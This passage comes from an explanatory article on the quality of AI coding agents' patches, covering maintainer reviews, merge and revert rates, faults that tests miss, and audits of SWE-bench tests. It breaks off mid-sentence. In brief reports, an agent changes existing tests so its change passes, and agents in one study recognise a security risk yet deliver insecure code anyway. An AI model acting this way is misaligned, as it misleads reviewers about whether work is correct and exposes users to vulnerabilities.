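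In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. Its version passed all 26 of the human author's test cases, and METR judged that it worked identically to the human one. But it was longer than it needed to be, did not use a counting function the library already had, and checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. The researchers estimated that a person could fix all of this in 15 minutes.

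The estimated repair time averaged 26 minutes for the four passing patches, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for an average task, and 42 minutes across all 15 patches. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects, based on comparing each patch with the human-written one.

The two studies measured quite different things, so they don't show that agents improved from 0% mergeable to 38% in seven months.

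| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 95 |
| Average size of the human patch | over 500 lines | about 17 lines |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | five, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Reviewers | the researchers | maintainers who didn't know the source |
| Tests required in the patch | yes | no |
| Human baseline | none | 68% of golden patches accepted |
| Passing patches reviewed | 4 | 265 |
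| Accepted before adjustment | 0 | about 38% |

The size of the tasks and the rule about tests probably explain much of the difference. All four passing patches in the August study had inadequate tests, so the rule alone was enough to reject them. Chance could also have played a part. If maintainers accepted 38% of passing patches, they would still reject all four about 15% of the time. The August study is more useful for showing what work is missing from the patches than for estimating a rejection rate.

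### Why GitHub's merge rates are higher

Agents do much better in real projects. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and found that projects had merged 71.5% of them. The rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex but only 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, the highest rate of any task type, and 64% of bug fixes, the type closest to SWE-bench's tasks.

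Projects merge most of these pull requests, even though METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. One reason is that a merge often involves no independent judgement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that agents wrote to make programs faster. Among the merged patches, the person who had run the agent did the merging for 81% of those from Codex, 95% from Cursor and 84% from Claude Code. Of 306 patches that people merged for their own agents, 209 went in within an hour, nearly all of them without a written comment from anyone.

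The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged one of these patches after four minutes. It was supposed to save frequency data so that the program wouldn't have to recalculate it whenever the user zoomed in. The new code checks whether it has already saved the data for that piece of audio, but it never records which audio the saved data belongs to. The check therefore always fails, so the program still recalculates everything, even though the patch counts as a success in the merge statistics.

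Recorded human reviews were also rare in the larger collection. The counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) show that about 13,000 of the 33,596 pull requests had any recorded review, and that AI agents were the only reviewers of 7,625 of those. So people left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests. They may have read others without commenting, and Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of merged agent pull requests had become much more common by early 2026. But most of the merge rates people quote come from this 2025 collection.

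Rejections in real projects are also hard to interpret. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 38% to a lack of meaningful human attention, 23% to duplication of other work, 17% to failed builds or tests, and about 6% to incorrect or incomplete code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejections and found clear evidence of agent failure in only 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were related to workflow, such as a newer patch replacing the old one, and 33.1% had no visible explanation.

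A rejection may be deserved even if the maintainers don't explain it. *Merged, Not Measured* found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections it studied. The researchers then re-ran 23 rejected patches that had come with measurements of their claimed benefit, and 13 provided none of that benefit. Nobody knows whether the maintainers had noticed this when they rejected them.

### Comparing like with like

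Merge rates also depend on the projects where people use agents. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests that appeared under a developer's name but contained traces of an agent, compared with 78.9% of those without such traces. Within the same projects, however, they merged the agent-assisted ones 4.0 percentage points less often.

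This can happen if agents are more common in lenient projects. Suppose a lenient project merges 95% of human patches and 91% of agents' patches, while a strict one merges 65% and 61%. If human patches are split evenly between the two projects, their overall merge rate is 80%. If 80% of agents' patches go to the lenient project, their overall rate is 85%, even though it is lower than the human rate in each project.

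Pull requests openly labeled as involving an agent did even worse, with a merge rate 8.4 points lower than that of human pull requests for the same kind of change in the same project. The gap could reflect worse code, less effort by the person using the agent, or reviewers' distrust of AI. METR's blind review avoids the effect of that distrust to the extent that maintainers couldn't guess the source.

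A Microsoft report covers Copilot's coding agent on dotnet/runtime, the core of the company's .NET platform and a project with serious review. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers had the agent open 878 pull requests, and they merged 67.9% of those they had decided on by the end. The merge rate was 87.1% for Microsoft's own developers and 79.7% for outside contributors. The maintainers mostly gave the agent narrower tasks than people took on themselves, so its merge rate would probably have been lower on the same work people did.

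Many of the pull requests in that 67.9% were merged only after revision. Of the 529 merged pull requests with a complete history, 158 needed no further commits after a person first commented. Those 158 are about 20% of the 788 that the team had merged or closed, which is close to the 21% of attempts that METR's maintainers accepted before adjustment. The match is partly luck, because the tasks, models and projects differ, but a merge rate of 68% is possible even when only about a fifth of patches are ready as first submitted.

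The same project provides some evidence that an agent's setup affects how often its code gets merged. At first, the agent had no instructions and couldn't download the packages it needed to build the code. The merge rate was 38.1% before the team began fixing these problems and 69% afterwards. Few pull requests predate the fixes, and models improved over the same period, so the better setup can't be credited with the whole increase.

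Some pull requests were closed even though the code was good. In one, the agent followed an issue's request to make the .NET library reject some odd search patterns that it had always accepted. To get the tests to pass, the agent had to change several of them. A maintainer who read the test changes realised that the old behaviour was deliberate, and closed both the pull request and the issue.

### What happens after a merge

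If projects were merging a lot of bad AI-written code, they might revert many of those merges. Microsoft reports that the dotnet/runtime team reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). There were too few reverts to show a difference between the two rates.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from many projects for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex's and 14.5% for Devin's, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Kraishan identified reverts by looking for messages that mentioned them among later changes to the file each pull request had altered most. This method may count reverts of unrelated changes to a busy file, and it misses cases where somebody rewrote the code without mentioning a revert. The human rate is about 14 times the rate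 for non-agent changes in dotnet/runtime, which suggests that the method overcounts reverts, though the projects also differ.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used a stricter test, looking for later pull requests that repaired the specific change made by an earlier one. People and a language model checked the candidates. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

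So agents' merged code needed repair more often than people's, but not very often. This is compatible with METR's much higher rejection rate, partly because reviewers in some projects had already corrected or rejected the worst patches. Reverts and fixes also require somebody to notice a fault and care enough to act within a few weeks. A clumsy patch that works, like the one for splitting text that contains emoji, could stay in a project for years without being reverted or fixed.

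## Whether the rejected code is wrong or only badly written

Maintainers reject code that works but is clumsy, as well as code that gives wrong answers, so a rejection rate doesn't show how much harm the rejected patches would have done. Clearer instructions or a round of comments could fix most of them if they only break a project's style rules, but if most give wrong answers, anyone who merges code because the tests passed is shipping bugs.

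### The reasons METR's maintainers gave

METR's maintainers could say they rejected a patch mainly because it didn't solve the issue or had bugs ("core functionality"), because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for instance if it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more patches that had passed the grader without properly solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would once have failed the grader now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on it than Anthropic's models.

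As Anthropic's models improved, their typical failure shifted from wrong code towards badly written code, which fits the view that the gap is narrowing. But recording only the main reason for a rejection can leave out other faults. A maintainer who dislikes a patch's design may stop reading before finding its bugs, and these maintainers had no test results. Some of the patches they rejected for poor quality were probably wrong as well.

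The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. Out of every 100 passing patches, they accepted 38 and rated about 57 as more than 80% of the way to mergeable. If all the accepted patches were rated that highly, about 19 of the 62 rejected patches needed only a little more work. The same calculation for the golden patches gives 17 of 32 rejected patches. The agents' rejected patches therefore tended to have bigger problems than the rejected human ones, though a badly designed patch can need a lot of work even if it works correctly.

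We can roughly estimate how many rejections concern wrong code. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and about 20% failed. Suppose 20 of METR's 100 passing patches gave wrong results and the maintainers rejected all 20. If they rejected the other 80 at the same rate as golden patches (32%), that adds about 26 rejections. The remaining 16 or so would be for code that works but is worse than what the projects normally merge. On these assumptions, about a third of the rejections concern wrong code. The true share would be lower if the maintainers missed some of the bugs, and could be higher if the harder tests missed some that the maintainers caught.

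### Which faults get past the tests

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) classifies the mistakes GPT-4 and a small Qwen model made on 2,268 short exercises. About 30% were wrong or missing conditions, 10.8% were misuses of library functions, and 5.5% involved a wrong index (an item's position in a list). The study covered only code that had failed its tests, so these figures describe the mistakes that tests catch.

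Faulty patches that pass the tests can have a different mix of mistakes from faulty patches overall. Suppose 80 of 100 faulty patches crash on ordinary input and 20 mishandle an unusual case. If the tests catch 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, 4 patches that crash will pass, along with 14 that mishandle an unusual case. A reviewer who sees only passing patches will then find that most of the faulty ones mishandle an unusual case, although only a fifth of the original 100 did.

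### Boundaries and indexes

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that input handling and boundary logic cause a disproportionate share of the failures in model-written code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) prints some real examples, including a function that a model wrote to return one page of a list:

`start = (page - 1) * page_size`
`end = start + page_size`
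`return items[start:end]`

The function works for page 1, page 2 and so on, but it never checks the page number. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so with ten products at two per page, page −1 shows the seventh and eighth products. Page 0 is empty. The function should report an error in both cases. Another function, which divides a sum of money between several people, returns an empty list without an error when there are no people, so the money isn't assigned to anyone.

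Nobody had told the model about these rules, and many people would have left out the checks too. A reviewer who knows that the page number comes from a web address, which any visitor can edit, would probably ask what happens when the number is zero.

Tests written by a model often leave out edge cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how often such tests included the boundary values that each function was designed to handle. They included true-or-false values about 93% of the time, but empty inputs only 39% of the time, missing inputs 35% and negative numbers 24%. The tests did well when the source code made it obvious which values to try. If the author has forgotten a check, nothing in the code suggests testing for it.

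People also make index mistakes that tests miss. Collections-C, a library of data structures, has a function that removes an item from a queue and returns it. The queue can start anywhere in its block of memory, so the function converted the position the caller asked for, `index`, into the item's position in memory, `p`. But it then read the item at `index`. The two positions are the same when the queue starts at position zero, so a test on a new queue would probably pass. A reviewer might wonder why the function calculates one position and reads from another.

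In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o this bug and the human author's note that the correct item was the one at `p`. The repair was a one-word change, but GPT-4o instead rewrote the calculation of `p` and used a name that didn't exist, so its code wouldn't compile.

### Functions that don't do quite what they seem to

Suppose an agent has to remove the prefix `xml_` from file names and writes `name.lstrip("xml_")`. This turns `xml_report.xml` into `report.xml`, as intended. But Python's `lstrip` treats the text in the brackets as a set of characters, and removes characters from the start of the name until it reaches one outside the set. With `xml_max.xml`, it removes the prefix and then the "m" of "max", which leaves `ax.xml`.

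The result is wrong only if the rest of the name starts with "x", "m", "l" or an underscore, so a test with a few typical names will probably miss the bug. A reviewer who doesn't know `lstrip` may misread the line as the agent did, but one who does will be suspicious of a whole word in the brackets and will suggest `removeprefix`, which does what the agent meant.

Yu and colleagues found 25 patches for one issue that made a mistake of this kind and still passed SWE-bench's tests. The issue concerned how Django, a web framework, gives a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The patch had to put the password in an environment variable, a setting that one program passes to another when starting it. The Python function that starts the program accepts only text in these variables, so the golden patch converts the password to text first. The 25 patches left out the conversion and would fail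 if somebody had entered a password such as 12345 as a number. They passed because the test used the password "secret", which is already text. The issue didn't mention numeric passwords, so a lenient reviewer might call this an unhandled case rather than a bug, but adding the conversion takes only a few characters.

### Wrong assumptions about dependencies

An agent can also be wrong about how other software reports a problem. Say an online shop downloads product photos from a supplier and should show a placeholder if a photo is missing. The agent uses `requests.get`, from a popular Python library, and writes code to catch the error it expects when the supplier's server answers 404, meaning "not found". But by default, `requests.get` returns a 404 reply without raising an error, so the shop saves the text of an error page as a photo. The agent should have checked the reply's status or called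 `raise_for_status()`, which raises an error for a 404.

Tests tend to miss this mistake. Developers don't want their tests to depend on somebody else's server, so they replace `requests.get` with a mock, a stand-in that behaves as the test's author specifies. An agent that wrongly expects a 404 to raise an error will write a mock that raises one. The code for the placeholder then runs, the test passes, and a coverage report shows that the tests ran every line. A single real request to a page that doesn't exist would expose the fault, as would a reviewer who noticed that `raise_for_status()` was missing.

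Calling a nonexistent function is a less dangerous mistake than relying on a wrong assumption about what a real one does, because the compiler catches the first immediately but can't detect the second. For example, when Chong and colleagues asked for a function that returns the size of a table, GPT-4o and another model both called `hashtable_size`, which the project didn't have.

### Repairs that stop too early

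A patch can remove the reported symptom but leave the cause, or fix only one of several places that have the same fault. In libhl, another library of data structures, a function sometimes failed to release memory it no longer needed. The human author fixed this in two places, and GPT-4o fixed only one. A test would catch the other only if it ran that path through the code and checked for unreleased memory. A reviewer can look for every other place where the function should release it.

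Sometimes the test's author has thought of the second case. METR's *Research Update* (2025), the write-up of its smaller study, describes an issue in hypothesis, which generates example values for tests. Users wanted it to handle aliases, which are new names for existing data types. The agent's patch generated values for the original type but ignored any instructions the user had registered for the alias. Two of the human author's tests checked for this, and the patch failed both. It would have passed a less thorough test suite. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria are meant to catch omissions like this one.

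The libhl patch comes from the study by Chong and colleagues, who collected 212 small past changes to eight open-source projects written in C. The median bug fix was only four lines long. They gave GPT-4o and two smaller models the relevant file and the original description of the change. Two PhD students then inspected every patch by hand and agreed on all of their verdicts. Adding up their results for GPT-4o across the eight projects gives:

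| Verdict on GPT-4o's patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Correct | 69 |
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Uses names that don't exist, so won't compile | 29 |
| Changes nothing | 15 |
| Fixes only some of the affected places | 14 |
| Deletes unrelated code | 9 |

Seven of the projects had test suites, and 124 of the 143 patches that the researchers could test passed. But GPT-4o produced only 60 correct patches for those seven projects, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches (52%) were wrong. For FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video processing program, all 56 tested patches passed. Only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches were correct, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed were wrong.

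These figures are much worse than those from SWE-bench, largely because many of the original changes came without a new test, and SWE-bench excludes such tasks. The existing tests checked only that nothing else had broken, so even a patch that changed nothing could pass. The models were also old or small, and they had one reply each with no chance to run their code, so a modern agent should avoid many of these failures, especially code that doesn't compile. But developers still merge fixes without tests of their own, and for those, passing the existing tests is almost no evidence that the bug is gone.

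### Faults between files

Some code looks fine by itself but doesn't fit the rest of the project. Hypertropher-app, a web application built with AI tools and published on GitHub, reads its database address and several keys from environment variables, but none of the project's configuration files declares them. If somebody sets up the application from its files alone, the address will be missing. The type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, accepts the code because a program may read a setting whether or not it exists. The application also uses a package that is missing from its list of dependencies.

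A developer who already has the settings and the package won't notice either problem. A reviewer might notice one if a patch uses a new setting but doesn't change any configuration file.

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, built detectors for mismatches like these. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 336 attempts at 60 tasks from ten open-source projects, and the detectors found 67 faults. Of these, 65 (97%) got past all four standard checks: type checking, tests, a security scanner and simple pattern searches.

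That 97% is a share only of the faults that the new detectors found, and the researchers designed several of those detectors for faults that existing tools overlook. Only one attempt in eight had any such fault. The researchers fully checked 20 of the 67 findings by hand. For the other 47, they relied on the detectors, which they had refined until the known kinds of false alarm were gone. An undeclared setting isn't always a mistake, because many teams deliberately keep secret keys out of a project's files and set them on the server.

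The comparison between tasks is still useful. The detectors found about 45 faults per 100 attempts at tasks that spanned the whole project, but 16 per 100 for tasks confined to one file. Showing the models more of the project didn't reliably help. With only a task description, they produced 8 faults in 96 attempts. When they also saw the files that the real change had involved, they produced 18 in 72, though the mix of tasks and models wasn't quite the same. Faults involving undeclared settings did disappear when the models had the right files.

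### Working code that is insecure or slow

The evidence that rejected code is wrong, and not only badly written, is strongest for security faults. Ordinary tests check that a program does what an honest user wants, so they can miss a fault that lets an attacker do something more.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that had contained each one and asked six leading agents to write it again. For each vulnerability, they set three tasks of different sizes, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. One set of hidden tests checked that the code worked, and another attacked it.

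The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code both worked and withstood the attacks on only 25.1% of the tasks. An attacker could therefore have exploited well over half of its working solutions.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 207 lines and tested them with 33 checks of its own, and the result passed all 14 hidden tests of functionality. But it read the files with `new Yaml().load(text)`. By default, this call lets a file specify which kinds of object the program creates, so an attacker could upload one that makes it create dangerous objects. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe option from the same library. A reviewer who knew the library could have found the fault by reading that one call, but the tidy code and passing tests would not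 have revealed it to other reviewers.

Wu and colleagues chose tasks that involve security and favoured hard ones, so the 25.1% is not an estimate for ordinary code. They found the tasks through vulnerabilities in the original human code. Because the human code was vulnerable in every case, the benchmark can't show that agents are worse than people.

It does show which faults agents tend to avoid. They wrote working, secure code on 34.3% of the attempts where the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, but on only 0.7% where the danger was revealing data that the program should have withheld. Careful programmers habitually check the length of a list, but to withhold the right data, an agent has to know who is allowed to see what, and that wasn't in the instructions.

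Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% with hardly any loss of functionality. Two other models gained more than 15 points each, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one. This is good evidence that some of the faults come from how people ask for code. But the code for most tasks was still insecure, and the models still did very badly at withholding data.

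In an earlier benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57% of the tasks and secure code for 11.8%. Telling agents about the risks made their code safer but lowered the share of tasks with working code by about seven points. Newer models seem better at acting on such advice without breaking the code, although the two benchmarks use different tasks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that in 90 of 434 runs that produced a vulnerability, the agent had recognised the risk and still delivered the insecure code.

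Agents look better by a cruder measure. Kraishan searched pull requests from real projects for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. These results don't contradict the benchmark, because a pattern search can't detect problems such as a page that shows one customer another customer's orders. Agents may well avoid textbook mistakes better than people do and still miss rules that depend on what the program is for.

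Slow code passes tests because test data is usually small. A function that looks for duplicates by comparing every item with every other makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items, which takes no noticeable time. For a million items it makes about 500 billion. A reviewer who knows how much data real users have can spot the problem from the nested loops. Among the failures of Qwen3.8-Max, Wu and colleagues found display code that slowed down in the same way and text searches that could take extremely long on certain inputs.

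### Whether bad style counts as a defect

Some patches are hard to call right or wrong. In another of METR's tasks, an agent wrote a function for stdlib-js that runs a given piece of code on each item of a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the human author's returned nothing. The two also treated gaps in a list differently. The issue and the tests didn't specify either behavior, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which version was right. Differences like these may be common. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that for 29.6% of passing patches, a tool could find an input on which the patch behaved differently from the golden patch. A difference alone doesn't make a patch wrong, but a maintainer may know that the library's other functions all follow one convention.

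Maintainers also have a practical reason to reject working code if it is likely to cause a fault later, and duplication is the clearest example. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often write their own version of code that a project already has instead of reusing it. It cites earlier research showing that inconsistent changes to such copies are a major source of defects. These copies are hard to find because two functions can do the same job and look nothing alike. Reviewers' comments on the agents' pull requests were neutral or positive in tone, which suggests that people often miss this problem too.

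*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites two other studies with similar findings. In one, AI-written code had 63% more "code smells", features such as overlong functions that often indicate poor design. In the other, teams using AI sped up for a while, then slowed down as complexity and unresolved warnings built up.

But Kraishan found little sign of extra work in the first 90 days after a merge. The study counted later changes to each pull request's most-altered file and divided them by the size of the pull request. By this measure, none of the five agents' code needed more follow-up than people's, and Claude Code's needed the least. Dividing by size makes long patches look better, though. If a 50-line patch and a 500-line patch are each followed by five changes, the longer one appears to need a tenth of the maintenance. Claude Code's median pull request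 changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. But the undivided counts also showed no large excess for any agent, so this bias doesn't overturn the result.

Ninety days may also be too short for the harm to appear. A duplicate function does no harm until somebody needs to change what it does, which may not happen for years. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents' merged code needed somewhat more repairs than people's, but those repairs could have been for bugs that were there from the start. Badly written AI code plausibly causes later faults, but the evidence for this comes mostly from research on human code.

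How much style matters also depends on the project. The two projects in METR's 2025 study have hundreds of contributors, who need consistent code and documentation to work together. A script that one person runs twice doesn't need to meet the same standard. All 15 patches METR reviewed had at least three of the five kinds of problem it looked for, so fixing one kind wouldn't have made any of them mergeable.

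METR also says these standards may matter less once agents do most of the maintenance, since agents have better short-term memory than people and type faster. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, and duplicated code suggests a possible reason. An agent that wrote a duplicate function because it didn't notice the original may also miss the duplicate when it has to fix the original.

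## Whether stronger tests find what reviewers find

One more test would have caught many of the faulty patches described so far, such as the one that breaks on a numeric password. Rerunning a test also takes little effort, whereas a maintainer has to read each new patch. To see how much more testing can catch, researchers have run many additional tests on code that had already passed a benchmark's tests.

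### From ten tests to 764

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per exercise from about ten to 764.

EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT with an exercise's reference solution and some existing test inputs to get harder inputs. It then makes about a thousand variations on these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For half of the exercises, the researchers also specified which inputs are valid, so that a solution doesn't fail for mishandling invalid ones. EvalPlus runs the AI-written solution and the reference solution on every input and compares the answers.

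With stronger tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the solutions that had passed was wrong. In one exercise, ChatGPT had to write code that returns the items two lists share, in sorted order. Its code sorted the items and then put them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The code passed the original tests because the items in their lists happened to come out in the right order anyway. Two open models also overtook ChatGPT in the ranking under the stronger tests.

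Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also built much smaller suites by keeping the original tests and adding only those that served a particular purpose:

| Purpose of the added tests | Tests per exercise | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original suite) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Run every branch of the code that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch small faults planted in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
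| Catch other models' wrong solutions | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per exercise, chosen because they caught other models' mistakes, were roughly four-fifths as effective as the full suite. Tests added just to run more of the code helped much less, because a test can run a faulty line without using an input that exposes the fault.

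Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was supposed to check dates, but it rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. If the researchers hadn't rewritten these solutions, their new tests would have failed correct code whenever its output differed from a faulty solution's output.

### How many of SWE-bench's passes are wrong

Real projects are harder to test than short exercises because the tester has to find the relevant code and set up its dependencies. In 2025, two groups tried stronger testing on SWE-bench.

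The study *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined 877 passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three agents. The researchers first ran all of each project's existing tests, including those the grader skips, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

They then built PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the golden patch. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, gives a language model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards any with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers inspected 77 of those patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

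One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. In a certain mode, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point because it wrongly treated the coordinates as imaginary. The agent turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff's test exposed the error by trying to create such a point. The researchers had to look up how two other functions worked to reach the same conclusion by reading the code.

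A typical undecided case came from Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users saved certain figures to a file. Both patches stopped the crash, but a reloaded figure still had its drawing surface only with the golden patch, not with the agent's. The issue didn't mention this, so a test could show the difference but not which behaviour was right.

Extrapolating from the 22 definite failures, the researchers estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong. The figure would be about 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong too.

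*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for about $1.60 per task. When the golden patch and an agent's patch got different results on these tests, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been inadequate. One task, from the charting library seaborn, was to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test left out both coordinates of a point, and an agent's patch that passed it crashed when only one was missing.

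The researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that passed those tests were wrong. They also found a bug in the grader, which reads test results from a text log. It sometimes misread the results, for instance when one ran over two lines, and so missed failures in about 79 other patches. Correcting both problems changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark.

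The later project *SWE-ABS*, by Yu and colleagues, found that about 20% of 11,041 passing patches were wrong, while UTBoost's tests rejected only about 1% of the same patches. Much of the improvement came from using wrong answers to design the tests, as with EvalPlus. A first set of AI-written tests lowered the agents' scores by 10.3 percentage points on average. Adding tests for lines of code that the first set hadn't run increased the drop to 11.3 points. The researchers then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them, which increased the drop to 14.6 points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

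An audit's estimate of the share of wrong patches therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the researchers check the patches, and also on how they treat behaviour that the issue didn't specify. The PatchDiff researchers might have called some of the 20% undecided.

Yu and colleagues also looked at why 100 of the patches failed the new tests. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Only one was an off-by-one error, so the page-count fault is not typical.

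### When the tests are wrong

These audits started from patches that had passed, so they were bound to find mostly false passes. OpenAI started from failures instead for its February 2026 account of why it had dropped SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

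In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch needn't share. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, show type information. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention, so correct patches that used other names failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, but the benchmark gave the agent the text of only one and ran the tests for all three.

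The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, but it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were close to impossible without inside knowledge, as OpenAI says, an agent without it would score at most about 84%. Yet the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. Good guesses may explain some of the difference, but memorization probably contributed too. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. On one Django task, the hidden tests required a setting that the issue didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

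OpenAI's later audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

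This audit found that some tests were too strict and others were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Even 9.4% may be too low, because nobody looked closely at the tasks that the filter didn't flag. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified, so Pro's harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

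### Why stricter tests can reject good patches

Every test assumes a right answer. The test is fair if the issue specifies that answer. Otherwise, the test's author has to choose one, and any patch whose author chose differently will fail.

The page-count function shows how easily this happens. Suppose somebody strengthens its test suite by running the repaired formula on many inputs and recording the results. The new tests correctly require three pages for 30 items, which removes a false pass. But they also require zero pages for zero items, so they wrongly fail a patch that sensibly gives the shop one page with a message.

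In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues include a step to loosen tests that fit the golden patch too closely. When they checked the results by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks still had tests that were too strict, and they corrected these before counting the rejected patches.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors together. The researchers collected 82,579 patches for 619 issues and used the official tests to label each patch correct or wrong. Coding agents then wrote their own tests for each issue, and the researchers ran those tests on every patch for that issue. The last two columns below apply the results to 100 patches, half of them correct.

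| Author of the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Correct patches kept, of 50 | Wrong patches kept, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 25 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 33 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 38 | 13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches, but a project that relied on them would reject half of its good patches. An agent that relied on these tests while working might keep changing code that was already right. Sol's tests sorted every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the issues, which was still the best result.

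The official tests used for the labels have faults too, though Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose tests seemed weak or too specific. They also left out the easiest issues, so agents' tests are probably better in everyday work than in this study.

Stricter tests don't always reject more correct patches. Opus 5's tests were nearly as strict as Sol's and accepted many more correct patches. Lu and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of good test-writing, and its tests got better at both accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones. After training, the model also fixed more issues on SWE-bench Verified, rising from 67.5% to 71.8%.

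### Differential testing

A tester who wants to do better than guess at inputs has several established methods to choose from. Differential testing, which EvalPlus and PatchDiff both use, works like this:

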